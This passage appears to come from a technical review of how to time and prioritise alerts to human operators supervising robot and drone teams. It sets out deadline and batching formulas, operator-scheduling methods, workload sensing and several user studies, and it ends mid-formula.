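No experiment described here supports a single maximum quiet interval for every robot team. Mackworth's half hour applies to people watching continuously for faint signals. The five-minute interruptions helped, but the experiment does not show whether ten minutes would have worked as well. Cummings and colleagues tested requests for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and these made no difference to how active people were overall.

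The answer also depends on what the operator has to do between alerts. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) distinguishes operators who watch robots' camera feeds continuously from those who respond only to alerts. For an operator who has to spot fogged lenses, a check-in every five minutes and relief after half an hour would be a reasonable starting point for a trial. An operator who responds only to alerts may need no such limit if the response margin leaves enough time to catch up and the software can detect the faults that matter.

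A team's designers could measure the limit in a simulation. In some runs, they could let the mission go without alerts for 5, 15 or 30 minutes, then fog one drone's camera and time how long the operator takes to notice the problem unaided. In other runs, they could sound an alert after the same periods and time how long the operator takes to understand the problem and respond.

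## How can a system work out when to alert?

Some events have a deadline. Suppose drone 6 is searching the far side of a lake, and in 40 seconds it will no longer have enough charge to fly back. Only the operator knows whether anyone could collect it from the far shore, so they have to decide whether to recall it. To find the latest time for the alert, we can work backwards:

latest alert time = moment the outcome becomes irreversible − slow operator's response time − command delay

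If a slow operator needs 15 seconds to understand the problem and give a command, and the command takes 2 seconds to reach the drone, the alert has to go out within 40 − 15 − 2 = 23 seconds.

The designer should use a slow response time, such as the time within which operators in a realistic test responded in 95 of 100 cases. If the designer used an average of 8 seconds instead, the system could wait 30 seconds before alerting, and any response slower than average would come too late. The deadline also needs a cautious estimate. If a headwind could bring it forward to 30 seconds, the system has only 13 seconds to send the alert.

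The 23 seconds are the longest the system can wait before alerting. It should alert at once unless it has a reason to wait, such as repeating a check to rule out a false alert or letting the operator finish placing a waypoint. If the result is negative, an alert would come too late to help. A drone 12 seconds from a power line would have needed to alert the operator 5 seconds ago, so it has to stop by itself and inform the operator afterwards.

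The limit also comes earlier when several alerts compete. If drone 7 reaches its point of no return at the same moment as drone 6, the operator needs 30 seconds to handle both, so the first alert has to go out within 8 seconds. If the system applied the rule to each drone separately, it could send both alerts at 23 seconds, and one command would arrive 15 seconds late. With three drones, even an immediate alert would be too late for one of them, so the drones need a default action, such as flying home.

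### How long to hold events that can wait

Many events have no imminent deadline, so the system can group several into one alert, which it sends every T seconds. To choose a good T, suppose each interruption carries a penalty C, events worth reporting arrive at a rate of r per second, and each event adds a penalty k for every second it waits.

Interruptions then cost C/T per second. In each interval, rT events arrive and wait T/2 on average, because some arrive just after an alert and others just before the next. The waiting costs rT × k × T/2 per interval, or rkT/2 per second. Together:

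cost per second = C/T + rkT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

best T = √(2C / (rk))

For example, if an interruption wastes 30 seconds of one drone's work, one event arrives per minute (r = 1/60), and each waiting event wastes a tenth of a drone's work (k = 0.1), the best interval is √(2 × 30 × 60 / 0.1) = √36,000, or about 190 seconds. All three inputs are assumptions, so this is not a recommended value.

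| Interval | Cost of interruptions | Cost of waiting | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| 95 s | 0.316 | 0.079 | 0.395 |
| 190 s | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.316 |
| 380 s | 0.079 | 0.317 | 0.396 |
| 600 s | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.550 |

Designers will rarely know the interruption cost C precisely, but T depends on its square root, so an error in C causes a smaller error in T. If they set C to 120 when it is really 30, a fourfold error, T only doubles from 190 to 380 seconds, and the total cost rises by 25%. Ford W. Harris derived the same formula in 1913 to calculate how much stock a business should order at a time, with the fixed cost of an order in place of C.

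The speed of reallocation affects the quiet interval only through r and k. A team that settles its auctions in 5 milliseconds needs the same interval as one that takes 5 seconds if both produce one reportable event per minute and waiting does the same harm. But if the faster team reports every role change and r rises to 100 events per minute, the interval shrinks to 19 seconds. The rate should therefore include only events that the operator might act on.

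The timer can start when the first event arrives. If events arrive at random, the best wait in this example is then 120 seconds, at a total cost of 0.300 per second. The system could instead send an alert as soon as three events are waiting, which lowers the total cost to 0.267, compared with 0.5 for reporting each event immediately. This method also needs a time limit, because a third event may not come for a long time. *Optimal Batching with Abandonment* (2026) analyses a similar rule that releases a batch when it reaches a certain size. In its worked example, the best size was 43 items, and much larger batches tied up value for disproportionately long.

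In the formula, an interruption is equally disruptive whatever the alert contains. If every item adds 3 seconds of reading, the best interval stays the same, because the operator reads the same number of items in total. If a list of ten items is harder to take in than ten separate messages, the interval should be shorter.

The formula also doesn't account for an operator losing track of the mission. With one event per hour, it gives an interval of about 24 minutes, but an operator who has to spot faults unaided would need check-ins much sooner.

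Operators who set the interval themselves may make it too short. In the *Supervisory sampling and control* experiment, people predicted a fluctuating signal and chose how often to sample it, with a cost for each sample. They tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best.

### Waiting for a break

A fixed interval ignores what the operator is doing when it ends. With bounded deferral, the system holds a message until the person is free or until a maximum wait has passed. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out the best maximum. If the chance of becoming free is the same in every second, waiting pays off as long as

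loss from one more second of delay < chance of becoming free in that second × cost of interrupting

Suppose a busy operator has a 2% chance per second of becoming free, and the penalty for interrupting is 30. The right-hand side is then 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. If the loss from waiting starts at zero and grows by 0.01 each second, it reaches 0.6 after 60 seconds, so the system should interrupt then if the operator is still busy.

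If the loss stays at 0.1 per second, it never reaches 0.6, and the system should wait for a break. A maximum wait is therefore useful only if the loss grows. Achloptas and Horvitz advise against waiting until losses rise sharply, and the deadline rule applies this advice to events that become irreversible. But their analysis covers one message at a time and assumes that interrupting a free person causes no loss.

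The method is promising in offices because most busy spells are short. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani analysed 4,803 busy spells of 113 colleagues at Microsoft. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes. We can calculate from the average and the spread that a message arriving at a random moment in a busy spell would wait about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell because more messages arrive during long spells.

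They also compared two people's email with records of when they were busy during a working week. A maximum wait of four minutes would have reduced the number of alerts at busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. They calculated these figures from logs, using the users' own rules for what counted as busy. A robot operator might have much longer busy spells.

We can now combine the three rules. The system alerts the operator at the earliest of these times:

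- the next break in the operator's work
- the end of the quiet interval
- the latest alert time of any waiting event

Suppose the last alert was at 0 seconds and the quiet interval is 190 seconds. At 50 seconds, drone 2's heat camera fails. At 80 seconds, the system detects that drone 6 is 40 seconds from its point of no return, so it has to alert the operator by 103 seconds. If the operator finishes guiding drone 3 at 90 seconds, the system can report both problems then, listing drone 6 first. If the operator is still busy at 103 seconds, the system sends only the alert about drone 6, since reading about the camera would use up part of the 15 seconds. It can report the camera failure as soon as the operator has dealt with drone 6.

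No experiment described here tests the whole combination. Its parts rest on arithmetic, office data and the laboratory evidence that alerts do less harm when they arrive at a break.

### Roles that flip back and forth

Two drones may be so equally suited to a sector that small changes in wind or position keep switching which one is the better choice. If they swap the sector six times during a quiet interval, a grouped alert could list every swap accurately and still be of almost no use to the operator. It's better to compare the assignments at the beginning and end of the interval and report only the differences.

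| Sector | Last reported to the operator | Changes since then | Now | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drone 5 | To 2, back to 5, to 2, back to 5 | Drone 5 | None |
| 21 | Drone 6 | To 7, then to 3 | Drone 3 | "Drone 3 has taken over sector 21 from drone 6" |

The comparison should start from the last assignment the operator saw. If they missed the previous alert, the next one should also include its changes. If no deadline is near, the system can also wait a few seconds for an assignment to stop changing before including it.

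Even if sector 14 ends up with its original drone, drones 2 and 5 may have spent four minutes flying back and forth while nobody searched it. The system should therefore count swaps and track search progress separately. If a sector is reassigned more than, say, five times in an interval, or if its search stalls, the system could send the operator one message: "Sector 14 keeps being reassigned and is not being searched." The system also should not cancel out events that a later swap can't undo, such as a drone entering a no-fly zone.

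We found no experiment on this way of reporting role changes. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) provide the closest support in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*. They calculate the value of a grouped alert by adding up the values of its messages and subtracting a single interruption penalty, which can rise with the number of messages. They warn that the summed value may be too high if several messages concern the same thing, as six reports about sector 14 would.

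### Is this alert worth sending now?

The rest of that paper is about expected-value alerting, the starting point for much later work. The system estimates the benefit of an alert and the harm from the interruption, and sends the alert if the benefit is larger. It needs probabilities for what the person is doing and how urgent the message is, a measure of the harm from interrupting each activity, and an estimate of when the person would look at the message without an alert.

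Suppose there is a 70% chance that the operator is steering a drone, when an interruption would cause a loss of 30, and a 30% chance that they are only watching, when it would cause a loss of 5. The expected loss from an alert is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5. There is a 20% chance that the message is urgent, in which case delay causes a loss of 1 per second. Otherwise the loss is 0.05 per second, so the expected loss from delay is 0.24 per second. If the operator would check the message list in 60 seconds anyway, an alert now would avoid a loss of 14.4, which is less than 22.5, so the system should not send it. If they wouldn't check for 120 seconds, an alert would avoid a loss of 28.8, and the system should send it.

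Horvitz and colleagues designed this method for email. Their software inferred a person's activity from their calendar, office sounds and computer use, and judged a message's urgency from its text. For robots, the main difficulty is quantifying the costs. The basic calculation also compares only two options, alerting now and not alerting at all, so the system can interrupt someone who would have been free 10 seconds later. Bounded deferral addresses this weakness.

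### When several robots need the same operator

Expected-value alerting deals with one person and a stream of messages. In a robot team, an operator who helps one robot keeps the others waiting, so later researchers also had to work out how to choose which robot gets help.

One solution is to let robots decline to join the queue. In Naor's model of customers, a newcomer joins only if the service is worth at least as much as the expected wait costs. If help is worth 10, each minute of waiting subtracts 1, and the operator takes 2 minutes per robot, a robot should join if at most five others are ahead of it.

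*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) adapted this idea to simulated boats that monitored water quality. A boat that carried on without help had a 90% chance of failing if its battery was low, 40% if it had entered a dangerous area and 20% if it was about to lose its connection. A failure took the operator longer to repair than the original problem. Each boat learned by trial and error when to join the operator's queue, based on its own problem, its remaining tasks and the length of the queue. The aim was to minimise the boats' idle time, which fell by up to 68% compared with a queue in which every boat waited its turn.

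The boats trained with fixed average rates of problems and repairs, and the researchers tuned the rewards by hand. If the weather changes or a new operator works more slowly, the learned choices may no longer suit the mission. The method also assumes that each boat detects its own problems.

A system that knows the robots' upcoming tasks can plan the operator's time in advance. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) does this with integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed constraints. Given each robot's list of tasks and how long each task takes with and without the operator, the method schedules the operator's help to finish the whole mission as early as possible.

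Choosing the help that most shortens the mission can mean helping a different robot from the one that would save the most time. Suppose robot A needs 100 seconds alone or 80 with help, and robot B needs 60 seconds alone or 20 with help. Helping B saves it 40 seconds, but the mission still takes 100 because A is still working. If the operator helps A instead, the mission takes 80.

Cai and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their exact method took about 8.3 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each, and about 296 seconds for three robots with 15 tasks each. They also developed a faster method that builds a good schedule step by step and then removes tasks that block improvement. Both methods need known task times and fixed task lists. If a team reassigns roles every few seconds, a schedule could become obsolete before the operator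 has followed its first instruction.

Restless bandit models allow for chance in how robots progress. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, which here are "restless" because they change even when nobody plays them. Robots likewise keep moving or get stuck while the operator helps another. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) gives each robot a series of tasks, with probabilities of completing each task or getting stuck, both with and without help. The objective is to minimise the total penalty over time, with later penalties counting for less.

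An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the team grows, so the system can instead calculate a separate priority for each robot, called a Whittle index. If robots had to pay a fee for each moment of the operator's help, the index would be the highest fee at which help was still worthwhile. If the index is 8 for a stuck robot and 3 for a slow one, the operator should help the stuck robot. Doubling the number of robots only about doubles the calculation time, and in simulations the result was close to optimal.

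The method requires known probabilities, and it assigns no penalty to switching the operator from one robot to another. It also assumes that robots change state independently, which is not true of a team that reassigns roles. If drone 3 gets stuck and its neighbours take over its sectors, helping drone 3 becomes less valuable and the neighbours have more to do. Ranking unsolved problems instead of robots might reduce this difficulty. "Nobody can search sector 14" remains a valid request even if the team reassigns the sector again.

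In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), Swamy, Reddy and colleagues tried to learn the priorities from the operator. The software records which of four robots a person chooses to control, then learns a score for each robot's situation that explains those choices. If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the model predicts that the person would choose them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. For a larger fleet, the software switches the operator to the robot with the highest score.

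In a simulation with 12 robots, the learned model picked the same robot as the true scoring rule 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler model. The simpler model treated every robot the operator had not chosen as needing no help, although some were just less urgent. Twelve people also managed 12 simulated robots significantly better with the software's choices than on their own. However, the software copies the operator's priorities even if they are poor, and it scores each robot separately. It also chooses only which robot comes next, so it can't determine whether to interrupt the operator at all.

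### Newer methods

Much of the recent work on sharing one person's attention concerns AI agents that do tasks on a computer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a piece of information. An agent can look for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The objective is to minimise a combined measure of delays, searches, interruptions and the person's time.

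No priority score calculated for each task separately can always be right, because the best order for two tasks can depend on a third. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

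Their own method calculates the extra delay each pair of tasks would cause by sharing one person, and uses these figures to choose the next step. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy and 18–31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask.

Some of the results suggest that an agent with other useful work may do better to ask early, because it can work while it waits. A drone that can search another sector while it waits could likewise ask about a blocked route right away. The results also suggest that an agent should be able to withdraw its question if it finds the answer. A robot team that reassigns roles would therefore remove a request from the operator's list as soon as a neighbour has solved the problem.

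Withdrawal does not always reduce the person's work, though. In one example, it lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, because it encouraged the agent to ask sooner. The model also assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that tasks affect each other only by competing for attention. The second assumption would again fail for robots that take over each other's work.

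*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) describes software designed to prevent requests from piling up. When a delivery comes in, the software simulates the outcome if a person or any of the idle robots took it, including the staff time the robot would need. It then uses a robot mainly when this is likely to reduce late deliveries. A drone team could do something similar by counting the expected operator time against a drone when it bids for a sector. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, instead train a robot on records of when human help was useful.

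### Can a system tell when the operator is busy?

Several of these methods depend on knowing what the operator is doing. The simplest evidence is how the operator uses the controls. A half-entered command or a rapid series of waypoints suggests an alert should wait, and a completed command followed by a few seconds of inactivity may indicate a break. But an inactive operator could also be thinking hard.

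Designers of coding assistants use similar clues. The software in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) holds back suggestions when a programmer types quickly, makes many corrections or has many errors. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study with 65 participants in which an assistant that took account of the programmer's state reached 90% preference, compared with 47% for one that was always present. These figures measure preference, not performance, and a late code suggestion does less harm than a late warning about a drone.

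Sensors can add information about mental effort. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) combined recordings from 83 people who did a memory task, used a driving simulator or played one of two video games. Their software tried to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. The table shows the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen hard moment a higher score than a randomly chosen easy one, which is a standard measure of success. Guessing would give 0.5.

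| Source of information | Score |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing, skin and muscle signals | 0.62 |
| Facial movements | 0.74 |
| Eye tracking | 0.83 |
| Combination | up to 0.87 |

Eye tracking alone was therefore almost as good as the best combination, which would be convenient in a control room. But the software failed in some applications that were missing from its training data, so a system trained on drivers or gamers may not work for robot operators. The software also learned to recognise how difficult the task was, which doesn't necessarily match how busy the person felt or whether an alert would disturb them.

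Forecasting workload would be even more useful, because the system could send an alert before a busy period begins. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2025) tried to predict workload one, two and four minutes ahead. Their 64 participants wore sensors while supervising a simulated aircraft and managing tasks such as fuel control and radio messages.

Forecasts based on 30 seconds of estimates of seven kinds of workload, including mental, visual and physical effort, had a moderate correlation (at least 0.5) with overall workload one or two minutes later. Forecasting four minutes ahead needed four minutes of past data. The forecasts were better than assuming that workload would stay the same. However, the tasks came in 7.5-minute blocks of low, normal or high demand, and real missions change less regularly. The forecasts were also judged against workload values from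 a computer model of the tasks, not from participants' own reports.

A moderate correlation can help the system choose between two moments for a routine message, but it is too weak to justify holding an urgent one. The combined rule limits the harm from a wrong estimate. If the sensors show a free operator as busy, the alert still goes out at the end of the quiet interval or at the deadline. An alert sent because the sensors show a busy operator as free interrupts the operator at a bad moment but still arrives in time.

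Designers may also have to adjust the system to each operator. Zhou and colleagues recorded people's gaze as they watched several robots, then had them replay the recording and explain why they had looked from one robot to another. Gaze patterns varied between operators. One operator might look at a drone for a long time because they are planning a difficult route, and another because they have nothing more important to watch.

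## What have experiments on alerting robot supervisors found?

The methods for timing alerts assume that people will respond in certain ways, such as helping the robot that the software ranks first. Researchers have tested such assumptions by having people supervise robots and varying which alerts they saw, who chose which robot to help next, or what triggered an alert.

### All alerts, or one at a time?

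In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues report two experiments in which people used robots to search a simulated office building for victims. Each robot followed its own route while the operator watched the robots' video for victims and marked them on a map. When a robot failed, the operator had to drive it by hand to its next waypoint, where it could continue on its own. The participants had no experience with robots, and each did three 15-minute sessions with different displays.

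In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots. One display had no alerts, so people had to notice failures on the map or the video. Another had a panel with a tile for each robot, which turned from green to yellow when that robot failed. A third showed only the oldest failure, and the next one appeared after the operator fixed that robot or declared it dead.

| Average total per session | No alerts | One at a time | All failures |
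|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the operator selected failed robots | 1,210 s | 1,120 s | 933 s |
| Time until the operator selected robots with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,548 s | 1,303 s |

Six robots running for 15 minutes add up to 5,400 seconds of robot time. If the totals cover all six, failed robots went unnoticed for about 22% of that time without alerts and 17% with the full panel. This difference was statistically significant, but showing one failure at a time was not clearly better than showing no alerts. Despite the faster detection, people covered about the same area, found about as many victims and reported similar workload with all three displays.

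All the failures in that experiment were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. In the second experiment, another 30 people supervised eight robots that could fail in four ways. A robot could get stuck, respond to commands 2–3 seconds late, send a frozen picture or stop updating its position on the map. A test with ten other people had shown that map failures took longest to fix.

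This made it possible to test scheduling theory's rule of doing the quickest job first. If one repair takes 20 seconds and another takes 60, starting with the quick one gets the robots moving after 20 and 80 seconds, rather than 60 and 80. One display therefore showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair. The others showed all failures or only the oldest.

| Average per session | All failures | Oldest only | Quickest only |
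|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims on camera that the operator missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False marks on the map | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

People who saw only the oldest failure fixed fewer robots but missed fewer victims. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the full panel drew attention away from the video, because people had to keep watching the panel and choosing which robot to help. But the number of victims found was again about the same with every display. A victim counted as missed only after appearing on camera, so people who kept more robots moving may have had more chances to miss one.

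The quickest-first display did not beat the full panel, as it should have if software can direct people's attention without making them less efficient. Lewis and colleagues think this may be because people lost the choice of which robot to help. When people choose for themselves, they can pick a robot that fits in with what they are already doing, but following a queue may force them to work out a new situation each time. Or people may have disagreed with the queue and ignored it.

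Another possible explanation was that the queues sent people back and forth between distant robots. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, checked this by measuring the distance between each robot a person selected and the one before. In the second experiment, the average distances were 42.6 for the full panel, 43.0 for quickest-first and 45.4 for oldest-first, with no significant differences. In the first experiment, the distances were slightly longer with the full panel than with no alerts. Distance therefore does not seem to explain the result. The loss of choice remains a possible explanation, but neither experiment tested it directly.

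For the drone team, these results favour a list of all open problems if the operator's main job is to keep drones flying. If the operator must search the pictures for victims, showing fewer problems at once may help. The panel's coloured tiles let people choose when to look, so a tone for every failure could have been much more disruptive.

### Should software advise or dictate?

A system can show every problem and also recommend where to start. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), using the game where robots carry objects out of a maze before it blows up.

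In the first experiment, 16 people played with two, four, six and eight robots. They scored best with four to six. With eight, they could have matched their six-robot scores by leaving two robots outside, but only three people did. Many sent in too many robots towards the end and then had to rush them out.

The researchers used these observations to simulate the game and look for a better way to divide the operator's attention. Each plan ranked the four kinds of help a robot could need, with a separate ranking for each of the eight minutes. Four kinds of help can be ranked in 24 orders, so there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible plans. The best plan they found gave low priority to sending robots into the maze during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that this plan would raise the score by almost three points.

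Twelve new people then supervised eight robots in three ways. In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but people could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they clicked "Next" and the software chose the robot.

Scores did not differ significantly between the modes, although the average was lowest in automatic mode. The software's plan was good in theory, but people took about 1.6 seconds longer per robot in automatic mode than in manual mode, probably because they had to work out why the software had chosen that robot. When the researchers added this delay to their simulation, its predictions matched the results.

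A computer upgrade also made the predictions less accurate. It increased the mouse wheel's sensitivity, which cut the time for the game's map searches from 20 seconds to 15 and raised scores. Since such a small change had this effect, a change of operator or weather could easily make a calculated plan for a drone team unreliable.

In guided mode, people's choices matched the software's about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in manual mode, where they saw no recommendations. Nine of the 12 participants did not consider the recommendations ideal or important, but several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might have missed. Eight preferred guided mode, and eight liked automatic mode least, although it had the lowest reported workload.

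Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators rather than dictate to them. The experiment supports this on grounds of preference and caution, but with only 12 people, it could not show that guidance improves performance.

In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested advice about when to leave a robot. Forty-eight people worked in pairs with 24 simulated robots, again searching for victims. In one 25-minute session, people received no advice. In another, a message and a beep suggested moving on after 30 seconds with the same robot. In a third, the software also switched them to a random robot if they had not moved within 5 seconds of the signal.

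The signals did not measurably change how many victims people found or missed. They did affect how quickly people marked victims in pairs where each person had 12 robots of their own. These people took an average of 88 seconds to mark a victim after it appeared on camera when they got the suggestion, 103 seconds when they got no signal and 129 seconds when they got the forced switch. In pairs that shared all 24 robots, the signals had no significant effect on this time.

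Gao and colleagues suggest that forced switches interrupted people's work and made them reorient themselves. The timing may have made this worse. People took about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot in the earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues used to choose the 30-second limit. The forced switch came at 35 seconds, when many people would have been about to finish. The switch also took people to a random robot rather than one that needed help, so the experiment provides little evidence about forced switches to urgent problems.

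A reminder after 30 seconds might help a drone operator if other drones are waiting. Taking control away from an operator who is halfway through steering a drone around a radio mast would be much riskier than interrupting a search of video for victims.

### Are alerts better than none?

In *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024), Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues tested people who had to keep simulated robots on planned paths. Every 5 seconds, a robot began to drift off its path. Six seconds later, it either returned on its own or stopped. People could also send it back. They earned 10 points per second for each robot on its path, 5 for one that had drifted and none for one that had stopped.

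The researchers recruited 22 people, mostly students, and analysed the results of 21, leaving out one who chose never to intervene. Each person supervised teams of three and six robots, with and without alerts, for two and a half minutes at a time. The alert was an orange symbol in a list beside the map. Without it, people had to spot the drift on the map.

With six robots, people reacted about 2 seconds faster when they had alerts, and the median number of stopped robots fell from two to zero. Two seconds is a third of a 6-second response margin. With three robots, people reacted about 1 second faster with alerts, but the number of stopped robots did not differ significantly.

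More than half of the participants said that when they had alerts, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One said that attending to each alert immediately made them lose sight of the other robots. Bahodi and colleagues warn that this could reduce situation awareness, and they recommend displays that encourage people to monitor the whole team. Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map.

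The alerts may also have led people to help robots that didn't need it. With six robots and no alerts, a median of 18% of the robots that drifted returned by themselves, because people were too slow to reach them first, compared with none in the other conditions. Stepping in early made sense in this game because people lost points for drifting robots and had no other work, but an operator who is watching video would lose time by doing so.

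The test was also unusually busy, with about 30 drifting robots in each short session. Visible warnings sped up reactions when something went wrong every few seconds, but the test did not measure how people respond to a warning after half an hour without problems.

Some alerts warn about the consequences of a problem instead of the problem itself. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for robots that explore a disaster area, often out of radio contact. When a robot returns with news, the software simulates many ways the mission could continue. The supervisor chooses which outcomes should trigger an alert. Suppose robot 1 has broken down and robot 2 is due to meet it. If robot 2 waits there for more than ten minutes in 300 of 1,000 simulations, the software estimates a 30%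 risk of that delay and can alert the supervisor before robot 2 arrives.

*Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024), a later study of people using such a system, found that supervisors made faster and better decisions and that mission performance improved. People with more trust in automation did better when they had alerts. The software can also suggest new tasks for the robots, so some of the benefit may have come from the suggestions.

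This kind of alert could suit a team that reassigns its own roles. The operator doesn't need to know that drone 2 has taken over a sector from drone 1, but may want to know that drone 2 will now probably run out of power before finishing. To predict this, simulations built for robots that follow a supervisor's instructions would also have to model the team's own reassignments.

### Fixed or learned timing

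The simplest trigger for an alert is a fixed threshold, which Jiang and colleagues compared with a learned rule. They had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one with the fixed threshold, one with the learned rule and one without alerts. Participants also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time. If the robot needed help, they could place a waypoint for it on a map.

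The fixed rule sent an alert in two situations:

- **Stuck:** the robot's position changed by less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds.
- **Inefficient:** the explored area did not grow for 10 seconds, even if the robot was moving.

The researchers chose these values by trying different combinations in simulation. The software was waiting to see whether there was a problem, so these are not quiet intervals, which hold back an alert about a known problem. The rule can also flag a sensible plan. For example, a robot that spends 15 seconds crossing familiar ground to reach a new area would set off the inefficiency alert.

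The learned rule came from records of 134 simulated missions. The software looked at the robot's recent movement, how much it had explored, nearby obstacles and the time since the last alert. It then estimated the total future reward from sending an alert now and from not sending one, and chose the higher. At each step, it gained a point if the explored area had grown and lost one if it had not. Alerts changed the reward as follows:

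| After an alert | Reward |
|---|---|
| The operator helps and the explored area grows | 6 to 11 |
| The operator helps but the area does not grow | −1 |
| Nobody helps, but the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Nobody helps and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for successful help is 1 + 10 / (1 + e^−A), where A is the gain in explored area. A gain of 1 square metre earns 8.3 points and a gain of 5 earns 10.9. With this reward, the software learned to request help mainly when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

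In the test with the real robot, the results were:

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

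People explored significantly more and reported significantly less workload with the learned rule than with the fixed rule or no alerts. The differences in trust and recovery time were not significant. Judging by the averages, about nine alerts per session led to no progress with the fixed rule, compared with about four with the learned rule. The number of useful alerts was similar, at roughly eight with the fixed rule and seven with the learned rule, so the learned rule seems to have reduced alerts mostly by removing ones that didn't help.

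This is probably the best evidence so far that better-chosen alerts can improve both a mission and the operator's experience. But the experiment does not show that the full method's complexity was necessary. In simulations with expert-like operators, the robots explored 199 square metres with the fixed rule, 224 with a simpler learning method and 232 with the full method. The researchers did not test the simpler method with people.

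The software also had no information about how busy the operator was. The penalty for a useless alert was one point whether the operator was idle or checking a picture. The rate of 10.7 alerts in ten minutes is still far above the one or two that industrial guidelines recommend. If eight robots each sent alerts that often, the operator would get one every 7 seconds. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of several robots competing for one operator's attention to future work.

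Alerting the operator only when help is likely to work could also leave them unaware of a hopeless case. If drone 4 is stuck in a tree and no command can free it, an immediate alert may be pointless, but the map and the next summary should still show its loss.

### Novices and experienced operators

An alert sent at the same threshold may come too early for one operator and too late for another. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, which ended the recording. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next. Their baseline for a timely response was 10 seconds after the robot got stuck.

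The 11 novices gave the robot less time to recover before stepping in than the 11 people with some experience and the five with substantial experience did. The robot explored more after help from the two more experienced groups than it would have alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot generally did better without anyone's help.

Novices were nevertheless about as confident as the most experienced group, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. People with intermediate experience rated themselves only 4.2 on average. Eight of the 27 participants did not complete these ratings, so the averages are uncertain.

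Most people, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. A request could give novices a reason to wait, if it comes after the robot has had a fair chance to recover. But novices often pointed the robot in a poor direction. Even a well-timed request would not show them where to put the waypoint, so they may also need a suggested solution.

More experienced people were more likely to want to decide for themselves when to help, so a quiet mark on the map might be enough to show them that a robot is making slow progress. This is a reason to let operators adjust non-urgent alerts. It is not enough to justify setting a different delay for experts, because the most experienced group had only five people.

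### Sharing alerts between operators

If a second person is available, the system can also choose whom to alert. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, with 20 people in pairs and one real nursing robot. The robot collected medicines from shelves while both people solved small Sudoku puzzles. One person was in the room and wore a headset that displayed requests for help. The other worked remotely through a screen.

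The software compared what each failure required with what each person could do. It also considered how urgent the failure was, how quickly the person had fixed earlier ones and how much of the work they had already done. If both people are able to fix the problem, the score for each is

score = u(1 + p) / (1 + u) − w

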